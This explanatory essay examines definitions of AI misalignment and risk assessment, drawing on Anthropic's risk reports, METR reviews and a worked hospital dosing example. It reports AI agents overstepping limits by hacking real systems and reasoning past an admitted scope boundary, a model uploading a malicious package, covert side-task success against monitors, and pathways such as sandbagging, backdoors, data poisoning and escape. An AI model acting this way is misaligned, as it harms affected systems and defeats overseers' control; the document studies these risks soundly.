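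Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes the idea of hidden misalignment further than Christiano did. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation performed by a model", as quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The computation is some part of the arithmetic that turns the model's input into an output, and "latent" means that the property need not show.

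To count as misaligned, a computation must be one that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's document on how its models should behave). It must also be able to influence the model's output. A model that schemes within a single forward pass (one run of the network, which produces a word or part of a word) therefore counts as misaligned even if the resulting text looks harmless. Mowshowitz reads the definition as excluding honest mistakes and failures caused by a lack of ability or information.

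Anthropic's definition is unusual because its "whom" is an imaginary reasonable person and its "what" is a mixture of ethics, law and a company document. Suppose a hospital manager wants the assistant to suggest cheaper, weaker drugs for patients who seem unlikely to complain. An assistant that complied would be intent-aligned with the manager but misaligned by Anthropic's definition. The definition applies to a computation, so the same model can be misaligned in one sentence and not in the next. "This model is misaligned" is therefore shorthand for a claim about how often and when its computations are misaligned.

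To observe such a property directly, a researcher would have to find the relevant computation among billions of arithmetic operations and translate it into something a person can judge, such as "the model is estimating which dose this doctor expects". They would then have to suppress that computation and rerun the model. If the suggestion changed from 8 mg to 5 mg, the estimate had influenced the output. If nothing changed, they would still have to try other patients and doctors, because the definition includes computations that could plausibly influence the output. Someone would then have to decide what a reasonable person would say about the result. According to the definition, the tools for a full understanding "may not currently exist".

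In practice, people rely on indirect signs, which are sometimes very good evidence. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of them wrote that an "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It then argued for continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. That agent can't have honestly misunderstood what was intended. But a model may not write down its reasons, so Anthropic's case relies on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Its report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

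Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but is not impressed by the evidence, which comes from tests that a model might recognise as tests. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic noticed only after the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

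Outsiders have had little chance to examine a model's computations directly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their assessment for the evaluation organisation METR "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only a report can check its argument for gaps, but not the computations the argument is about.

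Mowshowitz likes the definition but proposes two changes. First, it should refer to any developer's account of how its system ought to behave, so that it also covers systems built outside Anthropic. Second, it should require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified after weighing the reasons for it, because it can be right to break a rule, and in some situations every option breaks one. The dosing assistant would be in such a situation if one rule required a dose within a minute, another forbade any dose it had not checked against the record, and the check took longer than a minute.

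Neither repair would solve another problem, which Mowshowitz credits to the AI researcher Nate Soares. An AI might be sloppy in setting up a team of AI helpers or training a new model, and so create misaligned systems without performing any misaligned computations itself. By Anthropic's definition, this is a failure of execution that leads to misalignment. That seems a fair description, but it means that a developer can't prevent misalignment just by looking for misaligned computations.

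Mowshowitz objects most sharply to how the report classifies misalignment. The report calls misalignment "pervasive" if it occurs over a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it occurs under conditions narrow enough for training and evaluation to miss. For example, a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain. Such a model would pass its tests and misbehave when the stakes were highest, so it is hard to see why "context-dependent" should be the more reassuring category.

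The report also defines "high-stakes" misalignment by reference to a list of threats that Anthropic had already chosen, which involve deliberate harm. Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage at OpenAI was a by-product of agents pursuing their own ends, and that it was plainly misalignment in a high-stakes setting. This is a good objection to the list but a weaker one to the definition, which can cover an agent that knows its actions are out of bounds and continues, whether or not it intends harm.

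### Judging with hindsight

In November 2026 Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argued in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that much talk of misalignment can't be tested. Nobody can observe an intention, and "intention" can mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. After an accident, one can nearly always pick a meaning that makes the harm "unintended". If that is enough to prove misalignment, then misalignment can explain every failure and no evidence could count against it.

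Großmann proposes fixing the target in advance and judging the system against it. Courts do something similar in negligence cases, where they ask what a person could have known at the time rather than how things turned out. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would have had good reason to call it aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call the same system misaligned, and might have to reverse that verdict a decade later.

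The hospital shows why this matters. After six serious injuries in a year, an inquiry might conclude that the assistant was misaligned, since nobody intended patients to be hurt. But the assistant was missing the target that the hospital chose before the launch, the dose in its guidelines, no more often than in its first year. A verdict of misalignment would send engineers to retrain a model that was no worse than before, while the pharmacists went on missing errors. (Whether a system that stays on target is also safe is a separate matter.)

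Großmann's rule needs some flexibility, because nobody can write down everything they want. If the assistant began to suggest low doses for patients whose beds the hospital needed, it would be misaligned even if no document had forbidden this, because anyone at the hospital would have ruled it out if asked beforehand. But investigators who rely on what people would have said are guessing after the accident, when hindsight is strongest. A dated, written target leaves them less to guess about.

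Anthropic's definition can run into the same problem because it relies on a reasonable person with "full understanding of the situation". Großmann describes an AI that helps a drug company improve the way two proteins bind. Later a new pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work could now help someone build a weapon. If full understanding includes the pathogen, a computation that was acceptable at the time becomes objectionable years later. The definition works only if the reasonable person's knowledge is limited to what the model was computing and what it had grounds to expect.

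Fixing the date of the target doesn't settle what the target should be. Großmann separates choosing the target from finding out what people want and keeping up as their wants change. Even a modest goal, such as removing bias from a language system, requires choices. One well-known method removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which required someone to decide which association was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

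The system can also change the preferences it is measured against. After two years with the assistant, the hospital's doctors may prefer its usual doses because they have come to see them as normal. Its score for matching their preferences would then rise even though its suggestions had not changed. Großmann calls this performative target shift. It is a particular danger for systems that learn from preferences, because approval looks the same whether the system's suggestions merit it or the system has shaped what people prefer.

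### Choosing the target by a fair procedure

Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people disagree about values, and propose aligning AI with principles reached through a fair process instead of with one fixed set of human values. At the hospital, for example, a committee of doctors, pharmacists and patients could hear the evidence and vote on what the assistant should display.

Großmann considers this more plausible than assuming that one system of values is correct, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The objection applies even in a small case. Suppose the committee has three options: the dose in the guidelines, the dose the doctor usually gives, or no dose until someone has asked the patient. Each group has one vote and ranks the options as follows.

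| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Usual dose | Guideline dose | Ask first |
| Pharmacists | Guideline dose | Ask first | Usual dose |
| Patients | Ask first | Usual dose | Guideline dose |

The committee prefers the usual dose to the guideline dose, the guideline dose to asking first, and asking first to the usual dose, each by two votes to one. Whichever option it adopts, a majority would prefer another. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the target. Voting theorists have known about such cycles for centuries, and Großmann cites work that uses related impossibility results to argue that no single objective for an AI can satisfy every reasonable requirement.

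Even so, moving the problem can be progress. People who disagree about what the assistant should do may still agree that patients should have a vote and that no one person should control the agenda, just as people obey laws they voted against. Not every committee will run into a cycle. A procedure also produces what Großmann asks for, a dated target set before anyone knows the outcome. But people left out of the procedure have no reason to accept its result. For example, the children's clinic that bought the same assistant had no seat on the hospital's committee.

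### How much alignment is enough

Once the target is settled, a system can still be more or less aligned with it. Krueger observed that no AI system has ever been perfectly aligned, and developers' own accounts support this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. The company blames poor operational security and two alignment issues that it had already described in documents about earlier models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later analysis, Anthropic writes that it is expanding its alignment training, but calls this "unsettled science".

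Anthropic therefore does not claim that its models are free of misalignment. Its *Risk Report* argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable if "harm" means only active catastrophe, but adds that the report does not count a good deal of smaller harm.

Knowing how often a model misbehaves would help, but the available rates are hard to interpret. Researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog give rough frequencies for failures they found in simulated situations, but advise caution because they were deliberately looking for failures and often tailored the details to particular models. A model with a low rate may be better aligned, or the researchers may not have found the situation that would bring out its failures. The rates also don't measure how often such a situation would arise in real use.

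The number that would be good enough depends on what the system can do. The dosing assistant tries to please the doctor in 3,010 of its 200,000 suggestions, or 1.5%, and a hospital might live with that as long as a person checks each dose. Now suppose an agent orders and gives drugs by itself and takes a million actions a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a misaligned action that nobody can undo. The chance of at least one in a year is

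1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or nearly two in three, from a system that is 15,000 times less likely than the assistant to go wrong on any one occasion. Krueger and others have studied how closely the values of such an agent must match a person's, without settling the question. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list "clear, operationalizable red lines" among the things that researchers still need to define.

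## How risk assessment works

In a risk assessment, people estimate how much damage an agent's misaligned action would do and whether anything would stop it, then judge whether the risk is acceptable. Knowing that the chance of such an action is one in a million doesn't settle any of this. Engineers assessed the risks of missiles and chemical plants long before anyone assessed a language model. The procedure needs little change for AI, but the numbers to put into it are hard to find.

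### The steps

Many organisations follow ISO 31000 (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's guidelines on risk management. It defines risk broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a bank can apply the guidelines to its loans and a hospital can apply them to its drugs. Of its companion documents, IEC 31010 describes techniques for assessing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies the guidelines to AI.

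An organisation that follows the guidelines first decides what it is assessing and sets its criteria, including how much risk it will tolerate. It then identifies the risks, analyses how likely each one is and how bad the consequences would be, and compares the results with the criteria. Finally, it records and reports what it found. The criteria come first because a team that has already estimated a risk at 0.1 injuries a year will be tempted to set a limit that the estimate meets, such as 0.2.

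The hospital's team could identify hazards by following one dose from the patient's record to the injection and asking what might go wrong at each step. Its list might include out-of-date weights, misread units, and a network failure that leaves the doctor without a suggestion. Suppose it also includes a misplaced decimal point, which makes the assistant suggest ten times the right dose. Overdoses that large can easily kill, and simple software can prevent most of them. The board therefore gives this hazard a separate limit of 0.01 serious injuries a year, or one in a century.

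The team estimates that the assistant suggests a tenfold overdose once in 50,000 uses. The team expects pharmacists to catch 95% of these errors, and expects half of the uncaught ones to cause serious harm.

200,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4 tenfold overdoses suggested a year

4 × 0.05 = 0.2 given to a patient

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 serious injuries a year

This is ten times the limit, so the assistant fails, even though 0.1 injuries would be a small fraction of the board's limit of two a year for all errors combined.

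The team then adds a dose cap, which stops the assistant from displaying any dose above a maximum for each drug. If the cap stops 95% of the overdoses that the pharmacists would have missed, the residual risk is half the limit:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 serious injuries a year

Suppose the second 95% comes from the supplier's test of the cap on every kind of tenfold overdose. That figure applies to the overdoses that pharmacists miss only if the two safeguards fail independently, and they may not. For example, a frail patient who needs 1 mg of a drug might get 10 mg, an ordinary dose for a large adult. That dose is below the cap and looks normal to a busy pharmacist. If the cap stops only half of the overdoses that pharmacists miss, the risk is 0.05 injuries a year, five times the limit. The cap has to stop 90% of them to bring the risk down to the limit of 0.01.

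The error rate is uncertain too. If it comes from four overdoses in one year's records, the true average could easily be anywhere from one to ten a year, because small counts vary a lot by chance. At ten a year, the risk with the cap would be 0.0125, which is over the limit. A good report would give the board this range as well as the estimate of 0.005, and would state that the estimate assumes that the cap works and that its failures are independent of the pharmacists' failures.

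### Categories instead of numbers

Engineers often can't justify a figure as precise as 0.005, so the US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), lets them use categories instead. A "catastrophic" hazard could cause a death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A "critical" hazard could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A "marginal" hazard could cause an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, and a "negligible" hazard would do less harm than that. Engineers then choose a likelihood, from "frequent" to "improbable", and look up the risk for that combination of severity and likelihood.

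| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The table is easy to use but coarse. An appendix to the standard suggests that "frequent" could mean a chance of at least 10% over the life of the item, and "probable" a chance between 1% and 10%. Suppose the hospital uses the assistant for ten years and treats every serious injury from a tenfold overdose as potentially fatal. The chance of at least one such injury is about 63% without the cap, which is "frequent", and about 5% with it, which is "probable". The table rates both as "high", even though the cap reduces the risk twentyfold.

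The answer also depends on whose risk it is. If the software company has 1,000 customers like this hospital, it should expect 50 serious injuries in those ten years even with the cap, while most of the hospitals will have none.

The standard treats software differently because engineers can seldom use a program's past record to estimate how likely it is to fail. Instead, they combine severity with how much control the software has. A program that fires a weapon by itself needs much more rigorous analysis and testing than one that advises an operator. This approach seems sensible for AI agents too, since it is easier to find out what an agent has permission to do than how often it will misbehave.

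### Testing, managing and accepting

Risk assessment considers a system's safeguards and who can use it, as well as what it can do, so two products that use the same model can pose different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that share a model but have different safeguards. In a test without safeguards, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks on a stripped-down copy of the browser's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts. Mythos is available only to vetted users. Fable is available to everyone, but on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any request that Fable's filters flag, and the filters flagged requests consistently across the hacking tests. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

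Anthropic publishes capability tests with each new model and risk reports separately. The risk reports cover all its models together and consider their capabilities, the ways they could cause harm, and the safeguards against that harm. Capability tests can stop being useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company is less confident than before about an internal model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

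Risk management is the continuing work around an assessment. At the hospital it includes installing the cap, training the pharmacists, tracking how many errors they catch and repeating the assessment when something changes. The hospital's risk management failed because for two years nobody noticed the staff were checking less carefully.

Someone has to decide whether to accept a risk and answer for that decision. The hospital's board could accept 0.1 serious injuries a year if unaided doctors caused more, or reject 0.005 if a better product were available. In the US military, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only a far more senior official can accept a high one. A representative of the system's users must also formally agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, but the hospital's patients had no such representative.

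AI companies largely assess, manage and accept their own risks, although some laws now require them to assess certain ones. They can also change their own criteria. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one, and thinks companies should need much stronger reasons than they do now to loosen a rule. Companies do learn things that justify revising a threshold, but a hospital board that raised its limit from 0.01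 to 0.2 just after receiving an estimate of 0.1 would need to give strong reasons for the change.

### Anthropic's model of misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* applies the same kind of multiplication to misalignment, which the company defines as a hidden property of a model's computations. It takes the risk to be the total catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations after safeguards have done their work. It divides misalignment into a known kind and two unknown kinds, pervasive and context-dependent (the kind that tests may miss). For each kind,

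risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

and the three results add up to what Anthropic calls covered risk. The hospital's calculation had the same form: it estimated how often the error occurs, how often it injures someone, and what share of errors gets past the pharmacists and the cap.

Where the hospital had numbers, Anthropic has verbal ratings, each with an argument behind it.

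| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, examples exist | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low | Likely |

Anthropic's assessment of the risk from pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on its judgment that such misalignment is "very unlikely", because it does not rate the harm and is only moderately confident in its safeguards. It bases this judgment largely on not having seen such misalignment in earlier models or in tests. That is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden the misalignment, so the argument starts with the claim that they lack strong covert capabilities.

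The ability to act covertly can change from one model to the next. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task while another model monitors it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, succeeded at most 15% of the time, against the weaker monitor Anthropic used then. The company concludes that the newer model is not significantly better at undermining its oversight, because the monitor has improved too. This is convincing for the 13.9% result but less convincing for the 22% result, which is nearly 50% higher than the April figure.

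Anthropic's case that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe relies partly on repetition. To do serious damage, it argues, a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, and the company would notice at least one attempt. According to Mowshowitz, one of its monitors reads a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common coding agents might do something consequential. Suppose this were the only monitor and it recognised 80% of the bad actions it read. It would then catch 20% of attempts. The chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts would be

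1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 0.89

but the chance of catching a model that tried only once would be 20%. The argument is therefore much better against a clumsy model than against a patient one that waits for a good opportunity.

### Unlisted pathways and unmeasurable terms

The three kinds of misalignment cover only harm that occurs through one of what Anthropic calls eight pathways. A model might hold back effort on safety research, sabotage particular safety projects, hide backdoors in code, poison the training data of future models, escape to outside computers, run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, undermine research at other AI developers, or manipulate decisions in major governments. Anthropic argues separately that this list is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

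Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but doesn't accept that it is sufficient. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then prepared its defences against them, so good defences against those pathways are weak evidence of safety against anything it didn't think of. Similarly, a teacher learns little about how well pupils understand mathematics from an exam whose questions they have already seen.

The hospital's experience supports this objection. Even a long and careful list of hazards could have left out the one that caused most of the injuries, which was that good suggestions would make the staff less attentive. Nobody can list every hazard, so a team needs to estimate how much risk to add for the missing ones. It could record harms and near misses and count how many came from hazards on its list. If only six of the last ten did, the team should not present the total for its listed hazards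 as the whole risk.

Mowshowitz also calls the formula an "accounting identity", like the statement that a company's profit is its income minus its costs. One can in principle add up the expected harm from every misaligned computation, but Mowshowitz knows of no way to calculate the sum or use it. The ratings also have no strict definitions, so Mowshowitz finds it unclear what would separate "very low" from "low" or "medium".

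An identity can still be useful because it shows which term a piece of evidence affects. For example, a better monitor reduces the share of harm left unmitigated but does not make misalignment less likely. The hospital's formula is also an identity, but the hospital can count overdoses and watch pharmacists. Nobody has ever observed the catastrophe whose size Anthropic needs to estimate, so Anthropic's formula is not a measurement, and Anthropic does not present it as one.

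Where Anthropic does use numbers, its estimates span a wide range. For novel biological weapons, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then releases the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk for each group of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. For ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 a decade, which matches the range of totals that Mowshowitz reports. The highest total is 400 times the lowest, although no single factor varies more than tenfold. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest total is too low, partly because of the history of laboratory accidents.

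Multiplying the factors can also give the wrong result when they depend on each other but people estimate them separately. Anthropic considers it somewhat likely that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from pervasive misalignment it didn't know about. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that such misalignment must already have got past the company's tests and monitors.

### Why "very low" became "low"

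Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February 2026. In April, after assessing Mythos Preview, it changed the rating to "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it raised it to "low". The company attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, but says its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

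Losing some confidence in the arguments for a risk rating can justify raising it, even if none of them is rejected. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if its argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it isn't. If it is 99% sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 2 in 100,000. If some surprising incidents reduce its confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 11 in 100,000, more than five times as high, even though the company still thinks the argument is probably sound.

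Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case of unauthorised access to real systems, which the company's first search had missed. In all four cases, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the real internet. The incidents were surprising partly because Anthropic had not noticed them at the time. The company has since searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as bad. This should restore some confidence, though using Claude to look for its own misbehaviour has an obvious weakness.

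Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk "medium", and points out that Anthropic's own ratings rule out "very low", because the company rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages review the draft. According to The Next Web, the review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company".

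### Right conclusions with weak support

A risk assessment can reach the right conclusion for poor reasons. When METR, the evaluation organisation, reviews Anthropic's reports, it therefore records whether it agrees with a claim separately from how good the supporting analysis is.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the analysis. The model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and the alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic's report also gave little evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned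 goals. It was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

New evidence can reduce one concern in a risk assessment and increase another. For example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

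METR was more critical of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

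The survey had other faults. Its introduction told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and a heading asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on them, but following up only on the worrying answers can only make the risk look lower.

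Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR left its complaint about this statement out of an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review instead, because it assesses the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

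The reasons behind a correct conclusion matter because a developer has to decide whether to release its next model before that model has had months of public use. A developer that was right about Opus 4.6 because of a poor survey and an uneventful spring of public use has learned little about how to assess the model's successor. METR's suggestions, such as letting employees give any percentage and surveying more of them, would help with every assessment.

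One limitation of the reviews is that Anthropic had the right to veto them, including the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic redacted nothing from any of the three, and METR says it did not change its conclusions in October during Anthropic's review before publication. But the public could not have read a vetoed review, so it is hard to know how much the published ones depended on the company's approval. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

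### Eleven months without a filter

Every estimate of residual risk assumes that the safeguards are switched on. According to The Next Web, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to the models there and had around 133 million exchanges with them. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often without checks that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions.

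The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the filters and the records of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had no alerts to review, so it went back to the raw transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message the contractors had sent, which marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately trying to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 searched, since staff did not check a sample of the transcripts it had not marked.

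Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filters were still off. The company now says the report did not consider these platforms as a source of risk, and it has raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

Even a small gap in coverage can outweigh the quality of a safeguard. Suppose the hospital's dose cap is off on one ward that handles a tenth of the prescriptions, because an engineer disabled it for a test and forgot. The cap still lets through only 5% of the remaining overdoses on the other wards, but it lets through all of them on this one:

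0.1 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.0145 serious injuries a year

That is nearly three times the original estimate and above the board's limit. Improving the cap would not help much. Even if it stopped every overdose on the other wards, the ward where the cap was off would still contribute a risk of 0.01 a year, which is exactly the limit. A much cheaper remedy is to test the cap on every ward once a week by entering a tenfold overdose for an imaginary patient.

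## Aligned systems that are unsafe and misaligned systems that are safe

While the dose cap was off on one ward, the hospital's patients were at greater risk, yet the assistant was exactly as well aligned as before. It aimed at the same doses and made the same mistakes. A short argument generalises from cases like this to the conclusion that neither alignment nor safety guarantees the other:

1. A system is aligned if it fits a chosen target.
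2. A target can permit harm, rest on false beliefs or ignore third parties.
3. An aligned system can therefore be unsafe.
4. A system causes harm only if it has the ability and the opportunity.
5. A misaligned system can lack one or both.
6. A misaligned system can therefore be safe.

A target permits harm when the people who chose it want the harm or don't mind it. A landlord could have an assistant search tenants' leases for pretexts to evict them, and a well-aligned assistant would find more pretexts than a careless one.

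False beliefs can make an alignment target dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Suppose the hospital's guidelines recommend 10 mg of a drug, and researchers later discover that this dose damages the liver. The assistant would have displayed the dose the hospital intended, and patients would have fallen ill. A system's own false beliefs could have the same effect. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. If it sincerely believed this, an aligned model may have put real people at risk by mistake. Anthropic doesn't think the belief was sincere, because the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this more obvious,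 the model still took offensive actions.

Targets can also leave people out. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann cites work by Danielle Ensign and colleagues on software that tells police where to patrol. Suppose the north and south of a town each have ten crimes a week that a patrol would notice, and a program sends the town's only patrol wherever the records show more crime. If the patrol starts in the north, the records after the first week show ten crimes there and none in the south, so the program sends it north again. After a year the records show 520 crimes in the north and none in the south. Every record is accurate and the program does what the police asked, but the people in the south have had no patrols.

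A misaligned system can be safe if it cannot do much harm where it is used. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of a single model, starts from the observation that a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and succeeds. A model with a strong tendency to sabotage code can do very little harm in an app that suggests names for kittens. It would become unsafe if someone gave it access to a company's software.

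Neither alignment nor safety guarantees the other, but an aligned system is usually safer than a misaligned one with the same abilities in the same setting. Similarly, tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but you can't work out a person's weight from their height alone.

| | Safe in this use | Unsafe in this use |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The dosing assistant, aiming at the guideline dose, where staff miss 5% of dangerous errors | The same assistant where staff miss 30% of dangerous errors |
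| **Misaligned** | A chatbot that insults people against its developer's wishes, in a closed laboratory where a few researchers know to ignore it | The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |

### A lane change

In engineering, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy the people who want it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that value alignment is one kind of system requirement, since it also expresses what people want. Engineers derive safety requirements differently, by asking what harm the system could do, including when it does exactly what its makers intended.

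Khlaaf illustrates the difference with an automated car. The system requirement is that the car gets into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross a lane boundary if doing so would force any road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is doing 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and needs to move right, where another car is approaching from behind at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The other driver would have to lose 10 metres per second before closing the gap. If the gap is 20 metres and the driver reacts instantly, the necessary braking is

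10² ÷ (2 × 20) = 2.5 metres per second squared

which is too hard, so the automated car has to wait and may miss its turn. A gap of 25 metres would bring the braking down to exactly 2. If the driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time, so the automated car needs 35 metres. A car built only to the system requirement would pull out in every case, just as its passenger wished.

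Khlaaf complains that AI developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by treating a system that meets its intent as a safe one. A safety requirement is also a target, so a car that meets both its intent and its safety requirement is aligned with both. But someone has to think of the driver behind before writing that requirement, and passengers who only want to make their turn may never do so. Even a good safety requirement can fail to protect some people. Khlaaf's example covers only people who travel at legal speeds, so it would let the car pull out in front of a speeding driver, who might have a child in the car.

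Leveson makes a parallel point about reliability. The gun in the crowded shopping mall was perfectly reliable, and that made it no safer. An unreliable system can also be safe. If the dosing assistant crashed ten times a day and left a blank screen, doctors would look up the dose themselves and patients might come to no harm. Reliability and alignment both compare a system with what somebody specified or intended, whereas safety depends on what happens to people. The gap between reliability and safety is wider for software, because software doesn't wear out at random as a valve does. As Khlaaf notes, its failures come from its design, so a badly designed program can fail the same way whenever the same conditions arise.

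### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its system card, as quoted in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, calls it the company's best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin", but also says that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model Anthropic had released.

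Anthropic explains how a better-aligned system could also be more dangerous by comparing a seasoned mountain guide with a novice. The seasoned guide is more careful, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote and dangerous places. The added danger "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

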